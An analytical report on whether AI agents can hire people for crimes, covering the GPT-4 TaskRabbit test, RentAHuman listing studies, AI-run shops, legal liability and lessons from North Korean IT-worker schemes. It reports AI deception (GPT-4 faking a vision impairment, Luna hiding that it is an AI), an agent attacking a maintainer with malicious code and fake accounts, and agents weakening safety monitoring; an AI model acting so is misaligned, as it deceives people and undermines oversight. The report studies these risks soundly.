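*The TaskRabbit example*, a fuller account from the testing team, ARC Evals, shows that the idea of hiring someone came from the researchers. They told GPT-4 that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a human to open an account with a service that solves them. They also gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. GPT-4 couldn't use a browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it and described the screen to it.

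GPT-4 handled most of the hiring itself. It wrote a clear description of the job, offered $20, chose a worker and answered his questions. He had opened the account about 15 minutes after his first message. When GPT-4 tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA. It planned to pass the puzzle to a copy of itself, which couldn't have solved it either. A researcher replaced this plan with a reminder that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs, and GPT-4 went back to him.

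The worker solved one puzzle and then asked, apparently as a joke, whether he was talking to a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should make up an excuse, and told him that it had a vision impairment. It came up with this lie itself, although the false name in its instructions may have hinted that it should hide that it was an AI. The worker solved the next puzzle too, and GPT-4 gave him five stars and a 10% tip. By then the puzzle had expired, and the researcher ended the test.

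ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, adds that the model tended to make things up and that its complex plans often failed.

The hired stranger was the most reliable part of the scheme. He did everything GPT-4 asked, within minutes each time. But the work looked lawful, and he had a reputation to protect on a site where customers rate workers (he asked for a review). The test is good evidence that an AI from 2023 could instruct and deceive a stranger. It doesn't show whether an AI would think of hiring someone, because the researchers had already thought of it.

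### Who posts on RentAHuman

Three years later, in February 2026, a marketplace opened for AI agents to hire people. This was RentAHuman, where an agent ordered the Pepsi in Barcelona, and within two weeks it reported 539,000 registered workers. Krook treats such websites as the means by which agents could commit physical crimes. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected all 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February to find out what requesters were asking for.

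Of these listings, 99 (32.7%) came through programmatic channels, meaning connections built for software instead of the web pages people use. Of those 99, 47 came through a connection for AI assistants, and the other 52 came from programs with an access key.

A programmatic listing needn't come from an autonomous AI. A person can write a short program that posts listings, or tell an assistant exactly what to post. Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge this and look for further signs of automation. The busiest account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart. Several accounts reused the same wording, and some listings told workers to send their results to an address where software would collect them. Software very probably posted most of these listings, but these signs don't show that it had plans of its own, since an ordinary newsletter program also sends near-identical messages within seconds.

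Mehta and Deshkumar call 32.7% a lower bound because an agent that used the ordinary web pages would look like a person. The figure is a lower bound on the share of listings posted through software, but the share that an AI decided to post could be much smaller.

Some of the early activity probably came from people trying out something new. More than half of the listings date from the first five days, and the share posted programmatically fell to 24.3% after that. One listing, posted through the connection for AI assistants, offered $90 for the design of a robot's outer shell, with the explanation "I need a body." An agent may have written this unprompted, or its owner may have meant it as a joke.

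One coding assistant seems to have posted seven listings for software and design work. Mehta and Deshkumar think such an assistant could hire people without the programmer's knowledge. They couldn't rule out that a person controlled the account, so the case is unconfirmed but worth investigating.

### How much of it was abuse

Two coders separately read every listing and judged whether it posed a security risk. Mehta and Deshkumar report their agreement as a kappa (κ) of 0.86. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

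κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means the coders agreed no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agreed. But the reported value doesn't fit the paper's other figures. The coders disagreed about 24 of the 303 listings, so they agreed on 92%. If each of them flagged about a sixth of the listings, they would agree on about 72% by chance, and κ would be about 0.71. Even if each had flagged half, which minimizes chance agreement, κ would be only about 0.84. Their agreement was still good, but probably not as good as the paper reports.

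The abusive listings fall into six classes:

| Class | Listings | Median price per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 |
| Credential and account fraud | 8 | $13 |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 |
| Referral and promotion fraud | 5 | $4 |
| Identity impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour |
| Authentication circumvention | 1 | $60 |

These classes add up to 35 listings, or 12% of the total. Elsewhere the paper gives a count of 51 abusive listings, or 17%, without explaining the difference. Some labels are rather broad. The coders classed the Pepsi delivery as reconnaissance, along with seven listings from one automated system that was checking publicly available information.

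The median price of $25 per worker is for all listings, including harmless ones, though the paper's summary gives it as the median for abuse. Most of the abusive classes were cheaper, as the table shows. Apart from two jokes priced at about a million dollars each, no listing offered as much as the sabotage recruits expected for arson.

The impersonation listings resemble the help that North Korean IT workers buy. Mehta and Deshkumar didn't identify the people behind the listings. The most explicit one was posted through the ordinary web pages, so it may well have been posted by a person.

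### Many applicants, few filled places

An AI that posts a job hasn't hired anyone yet. The paper's 303 RentAHuman listings offered 12,049 places in total, since one listing can offer hundreds. Workers appear to have filled 295 of those places, or about 2.4%, and 194 of the 295 belonged to just nine listings. The paper also says that 295 of the listings, or 97.4%, were at least partly filled, but this is almost certainly a mistake, because its next sentence treats 295 as the number of filled places.

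Other figures in the paper support the lower number. Only 85 listings (28%) were marked as assigned, completed or partly filled. One table gives a fill rate of 0.8%, which would mean about 100 filled places rather than 295.

The listings still attracted many applications. The paper gives two totals, 50,953 and 29,953, and even the smaller one averages about 99 applications per listing. The median listing attracted 29. Some of the abusive listings attracted between 70 and 90, so a dubious task evidently didn't deter everyone. But applying takes almost no effort, and some applicants may have applied in bulk without reading much, as the North Korean teams do with ordinary jobs.

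The workers also had reason to distrust the requesters. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 had no filled places. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that many requesters get workers to do a task as part of their application and then close the listing without paying. One of the two applied for a small social media task, did it, and received neither a reply nor payment. A single attempt can't show how common this is, and other requesters may have lost interest and closed their listings. If the practice is widespread, an organiser could get some small tasks done for free, at least until workers stopped trusting the website.

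### Seven screening rules

Mehta and Deshkumar also tested whether the website could have caught the abuse automatically. They wrote seven simple rules, most of which look for telltale wording, and applied them to all 303 listings. The rules flagged 52 listings (17.2%), of which the coders judged 51 abusive and one harmless.

There was only one false alarm, but the test was easy because Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after the coders had finished, then tried them on the same listings. They also added two borderline listings to the abuse count after the rules had flagged them. The rules would presumably do worse on new listings, especially once dishonest requesters had learned what the rules check. The result is still good evidence that the abuse was crude and that the website hadn't done some very basic checks.

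### What agents ask people to do

*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined a larger set of listings three months later. It uses 981 listings collected on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman, and focuses mainly on what workers have to do or reveal to prove they have done a job.

Of the 779 RentAHuman listings that actually advertised a task, 48.5% involved physical action, and in 37.1% the requester asked for a photograph. Those requesters supervise workers much as a distant criminal would have to, by asking for evidence and hoping it is genuine.

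RentAHuman labels some requesters as agents or bots. YeckehZaare compared 72 listings with such a label and 676 with a human one. At least one of three features (physical action, proof of location or repeated checks on the worker) appeared in 75.0% of the agent-labelled listings and 55.3% of the human-labelled ones. This difference might suggest that agents are using people to do physical tasks they can't do themselves.

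The comparison is too weak for that. Requesters choose some of the labels, and nobody verifies them. In February, the website had labelled 300 of its 303 listings as human, including all 99 that came through programmatic channels. The 72 agent-labelled listings came from only 20 names, and one name accounted for half of them. YeckehZaare chose the three features after looking at the data, and so treats the difference as a hypothesis for a new study to test.

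The type of job may explain much of the gap. Research fieldwork made up 30 of the 72 agent-labelled listings, and all 30 had at least one of the three features. Of the other 42, 24 (57%) had at least one, which is close to the human figure. Proof of location was rarer in the agent-labelled listings, at 2.8% compared with 11.7%.

Even in May, the market was small. Requesters had cancelled more than half of the 981 listings. YeckehZaare also searched two similar marketplaces and found one listing in total.

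### Shops with an AI manager

Better evidence comes from businesses where researchers put an AI in charge and watched what it did. Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm in April 2026, each with an AI agent as manager.

The shop's manager, Luna, runs on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs gave it $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and commissioned a mural. It also advertised jobs and interviewed applicants by phone, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026). It offered some applicants a job after one call of 5 to 15 minutes. Luna didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked, reasoning that disclosure would put off good candidates.

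The café's manager, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini. Fortune (2026) reports that Mona advertised for a barista, read CVs, held phone interviews and made offers by itself. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes how it also arranged the electricity and internet and obtained permits for outdoor seating. Mona sends the baristas their instructions through a workplace messaging service.

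AI agents can already hire people for ordinary jobs, and the people they hire mostly turn up and do the work. The agents are much worse at supervising people than at hiring them. One of Luna's employees was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and for months it only issued warnings and arranged training. Andon Labs eventually asked it to look up the policy and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

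Luna was less decisive than headlines such as *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) suggest. *A real-life Terminator* (The Star, 2026) quotes Andon Labs admitting that "we had to remind her to act". An employee told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest he had ever had and described his supervisor as "a damn near non-entity".

Other mistakes were just as basic. Luna chose a painter in Afghanistan to paint a shopfront in San Francisco, and it lost the staff rota the day after opening. Mona ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it ordered the bread too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. An Andon Labs staff member blamed Mona's limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. When an old order no longer fits, Mona forgets placing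 it.

Forgetfulness causes only minor waste at a café, but it could ruin a crime that depends on several strangers, because the organiser would have to remember what each one knew and what it had promised them.

Neither business has made a profit. In its first few weeks, the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, though part of that went on setting up the café. By November it still had fewer than ten purchases on most days, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. On many days, running Mona cost at least as much as the café earned. These agents haven't shown that they can earn enough to keep paying their staff.

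AI managers may improve quickly. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an earlier shop in the company's office that an agent called Claudius ran. At first Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes far too cheaply. The Next Web reports that most of the loss-making weeks disappeared after Anthropic gave it a newer model and better tools. It remained naive about contracts and impostors. That weakness would matter more if it dealt with criminals, since Anthropic's staff were mostly teasing it.

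Luna also has a real company behind it, Andon Labs, which signed the lease, formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. Moneywise reports that the company still approves large purchases. One person Luna hired said he had been wary because of AI scams. An applicant with such worries can check that Andon Labs exists and sue it if it doesn't pay him. He couldn't do either with an anonymous agent on a criminal market, so the shop is weak evidence of whether anyone would work for one.

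### Agents that misbehave

Luna and Mona had honest instructions and mostly tried to follow them. A more capable model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, behaved much worse in a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it.

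The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that no harm resulted. The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. This didn't reduce the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which may partly explain the difference. The original test ran with internet access and without the usual safeguards against hacking, so it is a poor guide to how often the model would do this for ordinary users.

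The model is not reported to have offered anyone money, so this wasn't a case of hiring. One of Krook's readers objected that an agent is unlikely to hide a plan from its helpers unless someone tells it to. This incident weakens that objection, because a model that invents several people to pressure a stranger is clearly capable of deliberate concealment. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment.

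OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A few days later, OpenAI described two more, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. In another incident, in June, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal. News reports of these three incidents describe agents interfering with computer systems and mention no payment to a person. There is no publicly established case of an OpenAI agent hiring someone for a harmful purpose, but three incidents are too few to rule out a payment in one of the other published incidents.

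### Which of the five conditions AI agents meet

The table separates what agents have done in lawful work from what anyone has shown them doing in a serious crime that relied on hired people.

| Condition | Lawful work | Serious crime through hired people |
|---|---|---|
| Workable plan | Partly: the businesses opened but don't make a profit | Not shown |
| Money | People supplied it | Not shown |
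| Willing people | Yes | Not shown; people did apply for tasks linked to minor fraud |
| Competent work | Mostly, despite poor supervision | Not shown |
| Escaping detection | Hardly tested, since the businesses operate openly | Not shown |

Only the third condition is clearly met, and only for lawful work. The fourth is nearly met, but contrary to what sceptics would expect, the TaskRabbit worker and most of the shop and café staff in the trials did their jobs, and the AI was the weaker party. Wages, ratings and courts help keep lawful workers honest, so these results don't refute the sceptics' view of criminals.

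The empty column is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Researchers can't hire people to commit a real crime to test whether an agent could manage them, and a criminal who had succeeded with an agent would be unlikely to publish the results. The model that runs Luna is also far from the most capable one available. Still, an agent that regularly organised serious crimes through strangers would probably have left some trace by now, such as an arrest or a helper's complaint.

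Today's agents could more plausibly manage a crime than organise one. A person could supply the plan and the money, as the researchers did for GPT-4. The agent would then only have to find helpers, which agents already do fairly well, and direct them.

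## Who is liable, and what has stopped such schemes

A person who orders a crime through an AI agent is guilty of it, even if the agent does all the hiring and the people it hires know nothing about the crime. English courts dealt with a similar problem in a sixteenth-century case about a poisoned apple. The law is less clear when an agent commits a crime that nobody ordered. Even a clear law achieves little if police can't reach the organiser.

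### The poisoned apple

Under the legal rule of innocent agency, someone who commits a crime through an unwitting person is guilty as if they had done it themselves. *Saunders and Archer* illustrates the rule. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she ate part of it and handed the rest to their child, who died. She didn't know about the poison, so the court convicted Saunders of murder and not her.

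Krook applies the rule to people who take jobs from AI agents. If an agent hires someone to rent a van and a criminal later uses it in a robbery, the person who rented it is innocent, like the wife, provided they knew nothing. The user who ordered the robbery is guilty, like Saunders. Under English law, helpers can be guilty without knowing the whole plan, but they must know the "essential matters" of the offence. Someone who suspects a crime and deliberately avoids finding out, which lawyers call wilful blindness, may also be guilty.

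Innocent agency works well when AI is a manager, because a court can hold the user liable for what the agent and its helpers do. It fails when AI is the organiser, because the rule requires a guilty person behind the innocent one, and the law treats an AI system as property, with no mind that could be guilty.

In a 2023 case that raised a similar problem, a man had told a chatbot that he planned to kill the Queen, and it had encouraged him. Krook thinks a person who had said the same things would probably have been guilty as an accomplice, since English courts have held that a few approving words can be enough. The judge accepted that the encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, but didn't decide whether the chatbot was to blame.

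### Crimes that nobody ordered

Krook is most concerned about three scenarios. In the first, an agent goes beyond a lawful order, for example by starting a pyramid scheme when a user asks for "lots of money". In the second, police can't identify the user, so they can't tell whether the agent followed or exceeded its orders. In the third, several agents pass work to one another and then to people, and each may have information about only a small part of the plan.

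| Scenario | User | AI agent | Developer | People hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent exceeds a lawful order | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable | Liable if they knew |
| Anonymous user | Not liable in practice | Not liable | Unlikely | Liable if they knew |
| Many agents and many people | Depends on intent | Not liable | Very unlikely | Liable if they knew |

Krook adds two more scenarios, one with an openly criminal user and one with a group of users, and considers the same four parties in each. Of the 20 results, he counts one in which a party is clearly liable, ten in which liability depends on things like knowledge or negligence, and nine in which the party isn't liable.

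These numbers overstate the problem because they count parties rather than crimes. Five of the nine are the AI agent itself, which current law never holds liable. If a court convicts the user who ordered a robbery and clears the person who rented the van, the law has worked properly.

A better test is whether everyone could escape liability for the same crime. By Krook's own analysis, this could happen in every scenario except the one with the openly criminal user, so in four of the five. But an anonymous user is still guilty under the law, just as a burglar is before anyone identifies him. The real gap in the law is crimes that no human intended, where the hired people knew nothing and nobody was criminally careless.

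PPC Land reports that in July 2025 the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, published a discussion paper warning of cases in which "no natural or legal person is liable" for harm that an AI system causes. The Law Commission describes the paper as a way to encourage discussion before any reform, so it is good evidence that such a gap in liability could exist, but not that the gap is large.

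### How much the law already covers

To close the gap, Krook proposes new strict liability offences, so prosecutors wouldn't have to prove intent or carelessness. The offences would apply to users and hired people who ignore commonly known risks, and to developers whose agents cause society-wide harm. One of his models is the English law on dangerous animals, which can make a keeper pay for harm an animal does even if the keeper wasn't careless. He also suggests making it a crime to knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards.

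A reader who replied to Krook online thought existing law already covered most of this. Victims could almost certainly sue the user who had asked for "lots of money", and a prosecutor could perhaps charge him if he had been negligent enough. Much the same questions arise when an employer gives reckless instructions to human staff. Conspiracy law covers people who agree to commit a crime, and wilful blindness covers many helpers who choose not to ask questions. The reader thought strict criminal liability was always a bad idea.

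The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how the law applies to new technology, has suggested that ordinary negligence principles in English law can deal with someone who harms others by using AI carelessly, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. However, CMS's *UKJT consultation* explains that the statement covers only private law, so it doesn't settle whether anyone has committed a crime.

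Civil claims also can't always compensate victims. An ordinary user couldn't repay people who lost $10 million in a pyramid scheme, and a court can't order an unidentified user to pay. Negligence usually requires that the harm was foreseeable, which is hard to prove when an agent does something new. Krook points out that foreseeability will become easier to prove as people learn what agents tend to do. Each published incident makes it harder for users and developers to say that they couldn't have known.

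The case for strict liability is weakest for the people hired. Anyone who accepted the Pepsi job in Barcelona could hardly have investigated the customer first, and honest couriers would bear most of the risk. The case is stronger for developers, who can test their agents and watch for misuse. But Krook accepts that developers can't prevent every attempt to get around their safeguards, so the law might punish a company for something nobody knows how to stop.

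### Deterring an agent that nobody can blame

Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) argue in *'Hard AI Crime'* that searching for someone to blame may be a mistake. A hard AI crime is one that an AI system chooses as a means to a goal and that no human intended or could reasonably have foreseen. Their example is a trading agent that manipulates a market because its only goal is profit. A court can't fairly punish the owner, and moral condemnation has no effect on the agent. But the agent does compare costs and benefits, so a high enough cost could stop it.

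They give an example in which honest trading is worth 2 units to the agent and manipulation is worth 10. The chance of detection is 20%, and detection costs 2 units in reputation. The expected value of manipulation is therefore:

0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.6

The agent will cheat, because 9.6 is more than 2. Now suppose that its designers make it count a fine of 100 units if someone detects the manipulation:

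0.2 × (8 − 100) + 0.8 × 10 = −10.4

Honest trading is now the better choice, because the agent counts the fine as a cost when deciding whether to commit the crime. The fine can therefore deter a computer program without anyone having to make it suffer afterwards.

The fine needed to deter manipulation depends heavily on the chance of detection. At a 20% chance, any fine above 38 units is enough, since 9.6 − 0.2 × 38 = 2. At 2%, the fine would have to be above 398 units, and a fine of 100 would leave manipulation more profitable than honesty. An agent that recruited strangers in secret might well expect a low chance of detection.

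The proposal suits a trading program better than the agents that have hired people so far. Luna, the AI shop manager in San Francisco, runs on a language model, which doesn't add up explicit costs before each action. Luna lost track of its own attendance policy and could presumably lose track of a fine. And a criminal has no reason to use an agent that takes fines into account.

Nerantzi and Sartor accept that designers could instead build agents to obey legal prohibitions outright. They prefer fines partly because the same method could handle civil law, where breaking a contract and paying compensation is sometimes acceptable. For violent crime, a flat prohibition seems safer, because an agent that misjudged its chances might decide the fine was worth paying.

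Other legal scholars want to reserve punishment for people. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) find a coherent case for punishing AI, but conclude that the drawbacks and the radical legal changes aren't justified. Krook doubts that punishing an agent would work, because a user could start a new copy and commit the same crime again. The Max Planck Institute's *AI Crime* project would punish only humans who fail to build in a mechanism for obeying the law or who carelessly hand their decisions to an agent.

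### Raids and prison sentences

The law has worked quite well against the people whom North Korean workers hire in the United States. *An American who helped North Korean IT workers rake in $17.1 million* (Gerut, 2025) reports that Christina Chapman, the laptop host in Arizona, told the FBI she had no idea North Korea was involved. But she knew the workers were using other people's identities. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) says she forged payroll cheques in the names of people whose identities the workers had stolen. She pleaded guilty to identity theft and to conspiracies to commit fraud and launder money. A helper can therefore be wrong about who is paying and still know enough about the fraud to be imprisoned.

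Several other hosts have received prison sentences. The table draws on the IRS announcement and two from the U.S. Justice Department.

| Host | US companies deceived | Money the scheme earned | Payment to the host | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | 309 | $17.1 million | $176,850 | 8 years 6 months |
| Kejia Wang | Over 100 | Over $5 million | $600,000, shared with Zhenxing Wang | 9 years |
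| Zhenxing Wang | Same scheme | Same scheme | See above | 7 years 8 months |
| Erick Prince | Over 64 | About $943,000 | $89,000 | 1 year 6 months |
| Matthew Knoot | At least 4 | Over $250,000 | $15,100 | 1 year 6 months |

The hosts also faced financial penalties. On top of his 18-month prison sentence, Knoot had to forfeit the $15,100 and pay the same amount again to the companies, so he lost money on the job.

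The largest recent operation became public on 13 October 2026. The Korea Herald's *US clamps down on N. Korean IT worker schemes* (2026) reports an Ohio indictment over a scheme that deceived more than 70 companies and earned about $3 million. Police arrested two Americans, whom prosecutors accuse of hosting laptops and helping workers use false identity documents between 2019 and 2026. *US raids laptop farms used to funnel $3 million to North Korea* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that prosecutors also charged about a dozen people based in China.

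In late September the FBI had also searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 computers and other devices. Greig asked the Justice Department whether these searches were connected to the indictment, but it didn't answer (*Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*, 2026), so the 187 devices may be unrelated to the 70 companies.

### What the raids achieved

Raiding a house stops the jobs that depend on it, at least for a while. An FBI official told reporters that each seized laptop potentially represents one deceived company. If each of the 187 devices represented one job that paid $8,000 a month and would have lasted another three months, the raids would have prevented about $4.5 million in wages. That is less than 1% of the highest published estimate of the scheme's annual revenue, and about 7% of the lowest total estimated from the MSMT's headcount.

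The Texas searches found fewer than five devices per home on average. In earlier searches, which began in October 2024 and which the Justice Department announced in June 2025, American police seized about 200 computers from 29 suspected farms, or roughly seven each. Chapman had 90. The decline fits the FBI's account that teams now spread their laptops across more homes, although a few police operations are a poor sample of all farms.

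The FBI attributes the workers' growing use of facilitators to better detection and police action. This is good evidence that both have an effect, since the workers wouldn't pay for help they didn't need. But the teams also want facilitators so that they can hold more jobs at once, so the extra hiring could mean either that the fraud is getting harder or that it is growing. Researchers expect the disruption from the October operation to be short-lived, according to iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers*.

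The sentences are supposed to deter other Americans as well. In Chapman's case, prosecutors argued that a lenient sentence would suggest the crime was "worth the risk". With Knoot and Prince, eight laptop hosts had been sentenced in five months, a rate of about 19 a year. If there were 400 laptop farms in the country (an invented number, but Nisos believes there are hundreds), a host's chance of a prison sentence would be about 5% a year. Many people would not take that risk for $15,100, but someone who is desperate for money or doesn't realise the work is illegal may never consider it.

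Law enforcement is also slow. Prince helped the workers for about four years. Knoot ran his laptop farm for about 13 months before the FBI searched his home in August 2023, and the court sentenced him almost three years later. An organiser who needs a helper for only a few weeks could finish long before the police arrive.

The people who run the schemes mostly stay free. When the Wangs went to prison in April 2026, eight other defendants in their case were still at large, and two North Koreans prosecutors charged alongside Prince are also fugitives. Krook expects police to put pressure on hired helpers when they can't identify the user. American police often know who the organisers are but can arrest only the helpers.

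Arrests can still disrupt many workers at once if they lead police to a supplier those workers share. CyberScoop reports that a Ukrainian broker who managed up to 871 identities had a computer sent to Chapman's farm for one of his customers. After Chapman's arrest, American authorities seized his website, and Polish police later arrested him. In November 2025, the Justice Department announced that he and four others had pleaded guilty. A broker like him is presumably harder to replace than someone who hosts computers, which takes only a spare room and an internet connection.

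### Where schemes can be interrupted

Employers' identity checks are among the best-supported defenses. The workers Chapman helped got jobs at hundreds of companies, but their attempts to work for two government agencies generally failed, according to the IRS. Agencies tend to check applicants more thoroughly, which may explain the difference. But two agencies are a small sample, and at least one North Korean contractor did get into a federal agency.

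Stricter checks also flag honest applicants. Suppose a company receives 10,000 applications, 20 of them from North Korean workers, and uses a test that flags 90% of the North Koreans and 2% of everyone else. It will flag 18 North Koreans and about 200 honest applicants. If the company investigates only people who fail two independent tests this accurate, it will flag about 16 North Koreans and four honest applicants. Real warning signs are not fully independent, so combining them would help less, but this is roughly why the FBI advises companies to combine several signs and then look closely. The FBI also warns that lists of banned names are unreliable and can harm people whose identities the workers have stolen.

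Hiring platforms can close accounts. The FBI has seen workers go through accounts and addresses unusually quickly, partly because of bans, so the bans do interrupt them. Nobody has published an estimate of how many jobs the bans prevent. Screening tasks posted by AI agents has worked in a test, but the test used the same listings that the researchers had used to write the screening rules.

AI companies have also closed many accounts, but the evidence that this reduces job fraud is even weaker. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have described their bans, but none has shown that the workers lost jobs as a result. North Korean programmers had jobs before chatbots existed and could probably keep some of them without AI.

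Payment services have had mixed results. American authorities seized 29 accounts that had handled money from the IT worker scheme, but the U.S. Justice Department says the accounts held only tens of thousands of dollars. The Wangs' scheme alone had earned more than $5 million, so most of the money had presumably already been moved. After the Binance theft, by contrast, companies froze almost half of the stolen money, most of it within an hour.

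Sanctions are slower. In October 2026 the U.S. Treasury sanctioned two Russians it accuses of laundering about $3.5 million each for a North Korean company (Greig 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*). It also sanctioned a senior employee of another North Korean company, Alis, who leads a group of IT workers in Russia. The Treasury had sanctioned Alis itself in 2024, which evidently didn't put it out of business.

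Finally, governments can try to dissuade people from taking these jobs. The FBI's alert warns the public that hosting laptops or attending interviews for someone else is illegal, but nobody has measured whether such warnings deter people. Those who want to stop may also be afraid to. Greig quotes an FBI statement that North Korean workers have hired Americans to go to laptop hosts' homes and intimidate them. This is evidence against sceptics' doubts that a distant organiser could frighten its helpers. An AI agent could try the same, though it would need to find someone willing to make the visit.

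### Organisers that nobody can arrest

Some of these barriers work by making people fear punishment. The threat of prison can't deter an AI agent, and it does little to deter officials in Pyongyang, which makes North Korea a useful comparison. Other barriers, such as identity checks, frozen accounts and the loss of a laptop farm, hinder organisers whether or not they fear punishment.

| Barrier | Evidence that it has stopped schemes | Would it bind an AI organiser? |
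|---|---|---|
| Employers' identity checks | Moderate | Yes, if the scheme depends on getting a job |
| Arrests of hired people | Moderate for single laptop farms, weak for the whole scheme | Partly: it would lose helpers but wouldn't fear prison |
| Payment services | Mixed | Yes, when a company can freeze the money |
| Hiring platforms | Weak | Yes, until it gets another account |
| AI companies | Weak | Strongly, if it runs on the company's model |

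North Korea and an AI agent differ most in the last row. A North Korean programmer whom Anthropic bans loses a useful assistant but can still write code and talk to his employer, whereas an agent that runs on Anthropic's model stops if Anthropic bans it. AI companies may therefore matter much more in stopping an AI organiser than their record against job fraud suggests. They have no such control over an agent that uses a freely available model.

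AI companies can also help when a person uses an agent as a manager, because their records may still contain the user's instructions. Krook notes that courts can order companies to keep these records. A criminal who gives spoken orders to a human accomplice leaves much less evidence.

Krook also discusses proposals to link every AI agent to an identifiable person, or to treat all of one user's agents as a kind of corporation that a court could fine. These proposals might help police find anonymous users and give victims someone to sue. But they depend on platforms and payment services refusing to deal with unregistered agents, and there is no evidence yet of how well that would work.

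Almost every scheme in which an organiser hires strangers needs new people to agree to take part, whoever the organiser is. Public warnings are therefore a promising barrier, and they are fairly cheap to test. A job board could show a warning beside suspicious advertisements to a random half of its users and compare how many people in each half apply.
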